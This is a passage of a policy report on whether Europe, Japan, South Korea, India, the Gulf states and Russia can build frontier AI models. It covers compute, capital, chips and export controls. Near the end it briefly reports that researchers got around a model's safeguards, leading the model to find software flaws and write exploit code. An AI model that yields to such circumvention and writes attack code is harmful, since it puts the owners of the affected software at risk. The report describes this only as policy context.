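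The bidding is already behind schedule. An informal call had drawn 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. But the Commission had received no formal bids when it moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October. Bidders often wait until the last few days, so that alone proves little. The next delay is more worrying, because EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the smaller projects until February 2027 so that national governments have time to settle their budgets. The larger projects now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

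Spain illustrates the budget problem. Its consortium, which includes Santander and Telefónica, wants one of the larger sites. The EU would provide the full €800 million for the second phase only if national governments contributed at least as much. As of October, Spain had secured €50 million for that phase and had not reached an agreement with Portugal, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).

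Some of the plan's terms also fit poorly with its aim of making Europe less dependent on American technology. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to supply chips, and stricter requirements are pushing bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). American hyperscalers may become major customers of the sites, and Open Future notes that the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions.

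### How close is Mistral to the frontier?

Mistral is the only developer in the EU with a serious claim to be near the frontier. Three engineers founded it in Paris in 2023, after working for Google DeepMind and Meta. Like others in Europe, they learned to train large models at American companies without leaving the continent.

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The company calls this the largest equity round by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, alongside an American investment firm and the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, €3 billion would pay for about a month of computing and infrastructure.

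Mistral has also had very little compute. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. Those chips would need about 25 years to train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 newer chips for a data centre near Paris. The new chips are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

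The European Union's largest opportunity is a one-gigawatt data center campus that France and the United Arab Emirates have announced in France, outside the EU's gigafactory plan. Epoch AI lists Mistral as the expected user, with about 500,000 chips planned for 2028. If the backers build the campus on time and Mistral can pay to use it, Mistral would have access to five times as many chips as a large gigafactory would hold.

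Mistral said that Large 3 ranked sixth among open-weight models on the public voting leaderboard at its release. That ranking doesn't show how many months Mistral is behind the American frontier, but its lag is probably longer than that of the best Chinese open-weight models, which were mostly four to eight months behind in 2026.

Mistral may trail Z.ai partly because of its strategy. A lack of money doesn't fully explain the gap, since Mistral's September funding round alone would cover more than five years of Z.ai's spending at the rate of early 2025. Mistral says its customers now care less about who has the most powerful model than about keeping control of their data and systems. It has an interest in saying so because it is behind, but it has more than 125 large customers, including Airbus and HSBC, and many of them may not need the best model.

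### Is regulation the cause?

Schmidt blamed Brussels, and some good evidence supports him. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. In July 2025 the heads of Mistral, ASML and other companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that might benefit from weaker rules have a reason to complain, but Mistral's chief executive knows better than most how much the rules burden a developer.

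The AI Act came too late to explain why Europe initially fell behind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, when no European company had anything comparable. The Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. Older rules, such as the EU's 2018 privacy law, could have contributed to the gap. But American developers must also follow EU law when they sell in Europe, so the rules give them no direct advantage there, although they can grow first in their large home market.

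France's Mistral builds large general models, while Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known AI developer, moved away from them in 2024. EU laws can't explain that difference, because the same laws apply in both countries.

Britain is a partial test of what might happen without the AI Act. It left the EU in 2020 and has no equivalent law. It has excellent universities and more venture capital than any EU country, but no independent frontier developer. DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014 to Google, which could supply far more money and computing power. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI computer, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Chatham House concludes that fully homegrown AI is economically and practically unrealistic for Britain.

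The comparison is imperfect because Britain kept most of the EU's privacy law and has expensive electricity. It suggests avoiding the AI Act is not enough to produce a frontier developer, but it can't show that the Act does no harm.

The other explanations vary in strength:

- Capital is the most convincing. A developer needs investors who will accept years of losses, and Europe has few funds large enough to provide the money. Even Mistral's record round depended on a South Korean company to lead it.
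- Market size matters because it limits revenue. A company selling across the EU faces 27 legal systems and 24 official languages. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 44 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services. The method infers barriers from low trade, so it probably counts some differences in language and taste as well.
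- Energy prices matter less than they seem to. Doubling an electricity price of $60 per megawatt-hour would add only about 5 per cent to a large data centre's annual costs, if the owner spreads the purchase over four years. Waiting years for a grid connection would do more harm.

Regulation can make some of these problems worse. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that the head of a German–Portuguese chamber of commerce named bureaucracy as German investors' main concern about a proposed gigafactory. This is one person's account and concerns paperwork rather than the AI Act, but slow procedures could delay a data centre more than any rule about models.

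The EU has begun to loosen the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that most of these rules would start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and that those for AI built into regulated products would start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. They also agreed to lighten some duties for smaller companies.

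These changes mainly help companies that use AI or sell it for particular purposes. Developers of general-purpose models must still document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. The delay would do little to help Europe reach the frontier if those duties were what held it back.

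### Could Europe build a joint developer?

Several groups have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. One detailed version, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute, would cost roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is about as much as the whole gigafactory plan, but far more of it would be public money. The proposal assumes the United States will keep selling Europe its best chips, and that governments will agree on who runs the laboratory, where it goes and who may use its models.

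CERN is only a loose precedent for a European AI laboratory. CERN's researchers publish their results and no company is racing to build a better particle collider, whereas an AI laboratory would compete with American companies for staff, and its best model could fall behind within months. The EU has started something much smaller, a pilot programme for AI in science called RAISE, which officials have compared to CERN. It began in November 2025 with €107 million.

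The gigafactory plan shows how hard it would be to concentrate resources. EuroHPC JU, the body running the bidding, expects sites in at least seven member states. A single site with all 600,000 chips would be far better for training a frontier model, but six or more governments would then have to pay for a data centre in another country.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend pooling capability regionally as one part of a wider strategy, but they think only a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace.

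### What would 15 per cent of the world's compute require?

Europe 2031 describes two paths for the whole continent. In the first, developers complete most of the data centres they have announced and policy stays about as ambitious as it is now. The capacity of Europe's AI data centres grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37 per cent of it in France. Europe's share of the world total rises from 5 per cent to 8 per cent in 2028, then falls back to just over 5 per cent as other regions build faster.

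The estimate of Europe's starting share may be too high. The forecasters put the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, Europe's 2 gigawatts at the end of the year would be nearer 3 per cent of the world total.

On the more ambitious path, Europe reaches 15 per cent of the world total by 2031, or about 56 of some 370 gigawatts. That would be 35 gigawatts more than on the first path. At Epoch's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost about $1.3 trillion, nearly six times the InvestAI target.

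The forecasters expect American AI companies to provide part of that investment. They also assume chip factories are already running near capacity, so chips for Europe would have to come out of other regions' supply, mostly that of the United States. Europe would use its place in the supply chain to obtain them. ASML is the obvious source of leverage, but withholding its machines would also leave fewer chips for Europe, and Washington could retaliate.

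The path also depends on Europe deciding in 2026 to build much more, and on governments choosing sites based on power supply rather than country. The gigafactory delays make both assumptions look optimistic.

Europe 2031 argues that other countries will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. If American companies owned many of the new chips, that protection would be weaker, and European governments couldn't easily use those chips to train a European model.

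### The case for specialising or adopting

The EU could instead leave the frontier to others and concentrate on using AI well. Chatham House finds that most middle powers already work on selected kinds of advanced AI, where they can build expertise without the cost of competing with the United States and China. For the EU, these could include AI for industrial machinery, medicine and European languages.

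Many more European companies could use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used it in 2025. The share ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to about 5 per cent in Romania. A manufacturer may gain more from starting to use a good model than from a European developer narrowing the gap with the frontier by a few months. Looser AI Act rules could also help adoption more than frontier development, because many of the delayed duties fall on companies that use AI.

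The main objection is that Europe would depend on foreign models, and in June 2026 a US order led to a sudden loss of access to two of them. Supporting one European follower would be reasonable insurance. The EU could easily afford several times Z.ai's 2025 budget. The developer would also need a large share of one data centre, which the gigafactory plan does not currently guarantee to anyone.

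## Can Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states or Russia keep pace?

None of these countries has a developer at the frontier, though each has something a frontier developer needs. Their governments have also started many AI projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, tracked 184 government-backed projects worldwide by June 2026. The United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. The investment total includes announced plans as well as money already spent, so it is a better measure of ambition than of working chips.

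Most of these projects also depend on foreign companies. CNAS found that more than three-fifths named at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involved an American company. A country that builds a national data centre instead of renting from Microsoft or Amazon usually still buys from Nvidia.

### Japan: plenty of capital, much of it abroad

SoftBank, a Tokyo technology group and Japan's best-known AI investor, has put far more money into an American developer, OpenAI, than into a Japanese one. It had invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025. That December, Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to give about ¥1 trillion ($6 billion) over five years to a new company that would build a large domestic model. That is about a fifth of what SoftBank had already invested in OpenAI. SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks were among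 the new company's expected founders.

SoftBank's stake gives Japan a share of any profits, but it doesn't let Tokyo decide what OpenAI trains or whom it serves.

SoftBank also has chips in Japan, where its telecoms arm said in July 2025 it had more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, with a combined speed equal to about 13,700 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take more than five years to train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. SoftBank has used its chips to build a Japanese-language model with about 460 billion parameters.

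Since 2024 the industry ministry has paid part of the computing costs of selected developers through its GENIAC programme. Many of these developers make models for the Japanese language or for particular industries. The programme has given more Japanese engineers some experience of training models, but it spreads the money over many small runs. The proposed joint company would change this approach.

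Preferred Networks, founded in 2014, is unusual because it develops both language models (PLaMo) and AI chips (MN-Core). Its language models are far smaller than the leading American and Chinese ones.

Sakana AI is better known abroad. David Ha and Llion Jones, two former Google researchers, founded it in Tokyo in 2023 with Ren Ito, a former diplomat. Jones co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Sakana became known for a cheap way of making new models. Its software combines parts of existing open-weight models, tests the results and repeats the process with the best ones. This avoids most of the cost of training, but it relies on models that others have already trained.

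In November 2025 Sakana raised about $135 million, which would cover little more than a day of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. Sakana's founders chose not to compete on scale, and they could hardly have afforded to.

Japan is also trying to make advanced chips again. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with government backing, plans to mass-produce two-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using technology from IBM. The government plans to provide about ¥2.9 trillion in total. Rapidus made its first working two-nanometre transistors in July 2025, but making millions of chips with few defects is much harder. TSMC began mass production at two nanometres in late 2025, so Rapidus would be about two years behind even if it kept to its schedule.

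If Rapidus succeeds, it would help Japan's chip industry more than its AI developers, at least at first. Rapidus would still need machines from ASML and customers that want AI chips made. Preferred Networks could be one, but developers would have to adapt their software to a chip that few people use, as Chinese developers have had to do with Huawei's.

Japan can legally buy Nvidia's best chips and has the money to buy many more. It is short of people who could use them well, because it awards relatively few science and engineering doctorates and has no frontier developer where engineers could gain experience. This may explain why SoftBank invested in San Francisco.

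### South Korea: memory chips and a contest for developers

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so South Korea profits when American companies build data centres. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Korean exports reached $930 billion in the first ten months of 2026. The government proposed spending 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) in 2027 on AI and on projects in chips, robotics and data centres, nearly twice the 2026 figure.

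In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest for a national AI model. The goal was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages until two were left. In January 2026 it dropped the teams led by NC AI and Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, then admitted the start-up Motif Technologies.

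LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage survived the second round, whose results came in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
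| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry eliminated the team with the best score. It acknowledged that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China, but judged the model harder to put to practical use.

The scoring system made this possible. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgements for 35 and users' for 25. According to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026), only 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the index. If the ministry converted index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points of the total. The teams differed by up to five points in the user evaluation alone.

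Some people suspected that developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis looked for signs of systematic memorisation or overfitting and found none, 안 reports. Motif objected to its elimination and asked for the detailed scores.

The ministry's choice makes sense if the aim is a model that Korean offices and factories will use, but it is a poor way to find the team most likely to reach the frontier, especially since the vice minister described Motif as having a small research staff.

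All the teams had little compute. CNAS gives unusually full details for A.X K1, the model SK Telecom released in December 2025. The company trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200s, later increased to 1,536. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each fragment of text, and it learned from about 10 trillion fragments. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for a training run:

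operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × fragments of training text

For A.X K1 this gives 6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 470 times as many. SK Telecom's next model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, but the ministry's support has grown slowly. Each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200s in the second half of 2026. Training a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra with that many chips would take about 30 years.

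LG AI Research's co-director said that small models alone would not close the gap with the big foreign companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

### South Korea's second attempt

The contest divided scarce chips among rivals, a basic flaw for a country trying to catch up. Officials came to the same view after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The companies competing in the contest told them that competing at the frontier would require pooled resources (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

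The government therefore planned a separate frontier project, to begin in March 2027. It would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares in the companies, which would have to raise matching private money. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. The project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, a more realistic goal than overtaking the Americans.

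The chip budget is about $290,000 per chip, nearly five times what Mistral borrowed for each of its newer ones, so it presumably covers much more than the chips themselves. One Vera Rubin chip does the work of roughly four to nine H100s, depending on how precise the arithmetic is. The cluster would therefore need between ten and 22 months to train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, which is slow but far less than 30 years.

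Concentrating the money has made the project harder to defend. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the National Assembly in October that officials had first meant to give the project to the contest's two winners. They changed the plan because giving each company ten times as many chips would have looked like favouritism, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026). An opposition lawmaker put the project's full cost at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and worried that the government would press companies to contribute. Others question why the older contest should continue. A professor quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds.

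The project may not get all of its money. 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported that the 4.7 trillion won would come from a new fund financed mostly by extra tax revenue from the chip boom. The opposition wanted to use that revenue to repay government debt, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). On 2 December the Assembly approved the fund but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to 박's *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (2026).

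South Korea is showing more will than most countries, but a windfall in tax revenue from memory chip sales makes its project easier to afford. If American companies bought much less memory, that revenue would shrink just as the project needed its next set of chips.

To get people using Korean AI, the government has also proposed spending 250 billion won on a free chatbot and AI agents that could serve about 10 million people a day, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The money would rent about 2,000 B200s, twice as many as each contest team receives for development. Separately, a fund that combines state and private money expects to invest more than 10 trillion won in AI-related industries in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026).

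*South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) describes a much larger plan to spend $880 billion on chip factories, robots and 18.4 gigawatts of data centres, but the plan deserves less confidence. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, data centres full of AI chips would alone cost about $700 billion, leaving little for the factories. Either the plan leaves out many of the chips or companies expect to find more money later.

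### India: engineers and users, but little money for a developer

Schmidt's two doubts about India still hold: its best researchers leave, and it lacks large training facilities.

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about $1.25 billion over five years for computing, data, training and start-ups. That is about $250 million a year, less than half of what Z.ai alone was spending in 2025. By late 2025 companies had made about 38,000 AI chips available to Indian developers through the mission, at subsidised prices of less than a dollar an hour. The chips vary greatly in power, but even if all were as fast as an H100, they would amount to about 2 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Many start-ups and universities have to share them.

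The mission's most important bet is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a national model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly one thirty-sixth of the total for GPT-6 Astra. That is more computation than SK Telecom used for A.X K1, so India's leading start-up has not been unusually short of chips by the standards of middle powers.

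Sarvam's first large release, in May 2025, disappointed many Indian developers because the company had built it on a Mistral model. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. They are designed for India's many languages and for speech, which matters in a country where many people find typing difficult. A small model can be very useful for these purposes without coming near the frontier in programming or science.

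According to CSET, Georgetown's technology policy centre, India combines its own technology with American technology. Sarvam and the state-backed BharatGen provide domestic models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply much of the cloud computing and Nvidia and AMD supply the chips. CSET finds that India relies on the United States much more than China does.

India's market is large but brings in little money. OpenAI has called India its second-largest market, yet in November 2025 it began giving users there a free year of its cheapest paid plan. An American company can afford this because its customers elsewhere pay more. An Indian developer would have to compete with a free product while trying to pay for its next training run.

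Foreign companies are also building much of India's new computing capacity. In late 2025 Google committed $15 billion to a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft said it would invest $17.5 billion in the country. These projects will bring chips to India, but mostly for American companies and their customers.

India therefore lacks compute mainly because it lacks capital. No American rule prevented Sarvam from buying 50,000 chips. It needed investors willing to risk billions of dollars, and they would need a reason to expect enough revenue from Indian customers to recover their money. A better-funded developer could also persuade some of India's best graduates to stay.

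Schmidt also called India a "swing state", after the American states that can decide an election because they could vote either way. The description fits India's users better than its developers. Hundreds of millions of people there will choose between American models, Chinese open-weight models and Indian ones. Indian companies can change models far more easily than they can replace a data centre, but the country's infrastructure leans towards the United States.

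### The Gulf: money and energy without enough researchers

The UAE came closer to the frontier in 2023 than it has since. That September, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb (six per parameter per token), nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

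The institute then turned to smaller models. The largest in its Falcon 3 family, from December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1, from May 2025, had 34 billion. Small models are cheap to run, so this may have been a good choice, but the institute stopped scaling up just as the leading developers began spending far more. A second Emirati group, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released K2 Think in September 2025, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open-weight models.

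Staying near the frontier takes a large team that improves its methods from one model to the next. The UAE has only about 11 million people, roughly nine-tenths of them foreigners. Its AI university, founded in 2019, has recruited well abroad but has to compete with frontier developers for experienced engineers.

The UAE's most important project now is a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi for other companies to use. Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned one-gigawatt site within that campus. The Emirati technology group G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost several times as much as South Korea's whole frontier project, but OpenAI would decide what to run there.

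A smaller project, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, already works in a similar way. CNAS lists it with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The emirate's government sponsors it to keep sensitive data at home, while Oracle operates it. Mulani uses the term "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty" for such arrangements, in which a country gains AI capability on conditions that tie it to the supplier.

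Saudi Arabia started later and is taking much the same approach. Its sovereign wealth fund created HUMAIN in May 2025 to develop data centres, models and applications. The company planned 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, about what OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. Its main language model, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic and has 34 billion parameters. The American developer xAI, an early partner, was to use a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom, so much of HUMAIN's capacity may also serve foreign companies.

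### What the United States asks in return for chips

The United States has required licences for advanced chips sent to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since 2023, mainly because it feared that China would get them or use them remotely. The conditions cover much more than chips. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42, which agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. Carchidi and Soliman see the partnership as part of an American effort to move the UAE away from Chinese technology.

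In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for the Abu Dhabi campus. According to press reports, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

Approvals came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each counts as one ordinary Blackwell chip, the full allotment would equal about 88,000 H100s per company, enough for either to train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in about ten months. The Gulf's own developers could therefore have more compute than any Korean team, if G42 and HUMAIN used the chips for training instead of renting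 them out.

Chinese companies offer an alternative. CSET reports that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, markets complete AI systems to foreign governments, so that countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia can run Chinese models on local hardware. But a Gulf state that accepts too much Chinese technology could lose access to Nvidia's chips, and Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

For now, a lack of experienced people is a bigger constraint than the need for American chip licences. The chips approved in 2025 were enough for a serious attempt to follow the frontier, but neither company had a team with a record of doing so. If one of them assembled such a team, the licences would become the main obstacle, because each new generation of models would need another approval.

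### Russia: declared will without the chips

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". People who quote the line often omit that he went on to say he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology.

Russia had real strengths at the time. Teams from its universities won the world's main student programming contest every year from 2012 to 2019. Yandex, its largest search company, had kept Google in second place at home. The government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, and in November 2025 Putin called for a national task force on generative AI, saying that Russia could not depend on foreign models.

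Russia's two main developers are Yandex and Sber, a state-controlled bank. In November 2025 Sber released the weights of GigaChat Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters that uses about 36 billion of them to process each fragment of text. It is slightly larger than SK Telecom's A.X K2, though size is a poor guide to ability. Sber says it trained the model from scratch, but the design closely resembles that of DeepSeek's V3. Yandex openly acknowledges that it started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, from the weights of one of Alibaba's models.

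Sanctions have made good chips scarce in Russia. The United States and its allies restricted exports to the country after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Nvidia stopped selling there, and TSMC stopped making the processors that Russian companies had designed. Russia's own chip factories are decades behind TSMC's.

Some chips still reach Russia through other countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers of a type built for advanced AI chips in five months. With eight chips in each, the servers would hold almost 9,000. Even if these were all H100s in one place, they would need more than eight years to train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. Russian companies don't disclose how many chips they have, but smuggling several times as many would still leave them far behind Chinese companies. China is short of good chips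 itself, so it can't easily fill the gap.

Russia has also lost skilled workers to emigration. The digital development minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept a cloud company, Nebius, along with many of its engineers. Russians who had learned to build large data centres are now building them for Microsoft, which agreed in September 2025 to pay Nebius at least $17 billion over several years for AI computing.

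The war also leaves less money for AI. Russia budgeted 13.5 trillion roubles (about $150 billion) for defence in 2025, or around 6 per cent of GDP. Some of this pays for military AI, but very little could help train a general-purpose model. Putin has sacrificed a great deal for the war and fairly little for AI, and those choices are a better guide to his priorities than his 2017 speech.

Sber has no legal way to buy the chips, which is a bigger obstacle than money. Its profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024 could have paid for a developer several times the size of Z.ai.

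### How the five compare

The table groups the two Gulf states because they have similar strengths and weaknesses. The times are for a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| | Japan | South Korea | India | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Ample, but much of it goes abroad | Strong while the chip boom lasts | Scarce for developers | Ample | Limited by war, though Sber is rich |
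| Talent | Good researchers, few with frontier experience | Several capable teams | Many engineers, but the best often leave | Few, mostly recruited abroad | Strong, but many have left |
| Education | Good, with few doctorates | Very good | Many graduates, uneven quality | New research universities | Strong in mathematics |
| Government will | Growing | High | Moderate | High | High in speeches |
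| Compute for one developer | SoftBank's 2025 chips: over 5 years | Planned project: 10 to 22 months | Sarvam's allocation: 18 years | Chips approved for one company: 10 months | Undisclosed, probably very little |
| Leading domestic models | PLaMo, Sarashina | Motif 3, A.X K2 | Sarvam 105B | Falcon, K2 Think, ALLaM | GigaChat Ultra, YandexGPT |
| Main foreign dependence | Nvidia | Nvidia | American chips and clouds | US licences and operators | Chinese models, smuggled chips |
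| Shortage that binds | Experienced frontier engineers | Compute in one developer's hands | Capital | Researchers | Chips |

Schmidt's conditions explain India and the Gulf fairly well, since India lacks money and the Gulf lacks talent. They explain Russia less well, because it arguably met most of them before 2022 and still had no developer near the frontier. Besides meeting these conditions, a country needs a supplier willing to sell it chips.

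South Korea has the best chance of the five. Several of its teams have trained large models from scratch, and one small company reached the world's top ten on an index with a fraction of the leaders' resources. South Korea can also buy Nvidia's chips without the conditions the Gulf states face. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 Blackwell chips to the South Korean government, Samsung, Hyundai, Naver and the group that owns SK Hynix. These are equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, more than a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year, although the five buyers want them for different purposes.

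South Korean companies could also pay for much more. SK Hynix alone made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025, ten times what the government plans to invest in the frontier project.

Suppose the project did raise 16 trillion won, or about $12 billion, and spent all of it on one data centre. At Epoch AI's price, that would buy about 0.3 gigawatts. With chips as efficient as those OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025, the site would have the computing power of about 280,000 H100s and could train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in a little over three months. Newer chips would shorten the training time. South Korea should also have an advantage in getting those chips, because Nvidia can't easily replace SK Hynix as a memory supplier.

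This would probably make South Korea a follower. If the data centre opened in early 2028, a Korean model trained with as much compute as GPT-6 Astra would appear at least a year and a half after it, and the frontier would have advanced by then. The developer would also need another large sum every year or two. Better methods and open Chinese research could shorten the lag, perhaps enough for South Korea to match China's best models if the new American controls slow China's progress.

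To lead, South Korea would need American companies to expand more slowly. But much of the money for its frontier project comes from selling those companies memory chips, so a slowdown would also make the project harder to fund.

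## Does a country need a frontier model of its own?

Like nearly every other country, South Korea will probably still have to rent the best models from abroad, even if its frontier project succeeds. A US order in June 2026 showed how quickly a country can lose access to these models.

### How the United States cut off two models

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June the company received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off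 both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model found several software flaws for them and wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company has an interest in playing down the problem, but if it is right, the order withheld little that attackers could not get elsewhere.

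According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The department based the letter on a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on an existing regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

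Both uses were new. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. The order also applied to foreigners from every country, including allies. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls (Cyber Security News, 2026).

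Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that President Macron said France would not buy models if "you can just flip the switch". It also reports that Britain asked for an exemption but was refused.

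### What China has proposed

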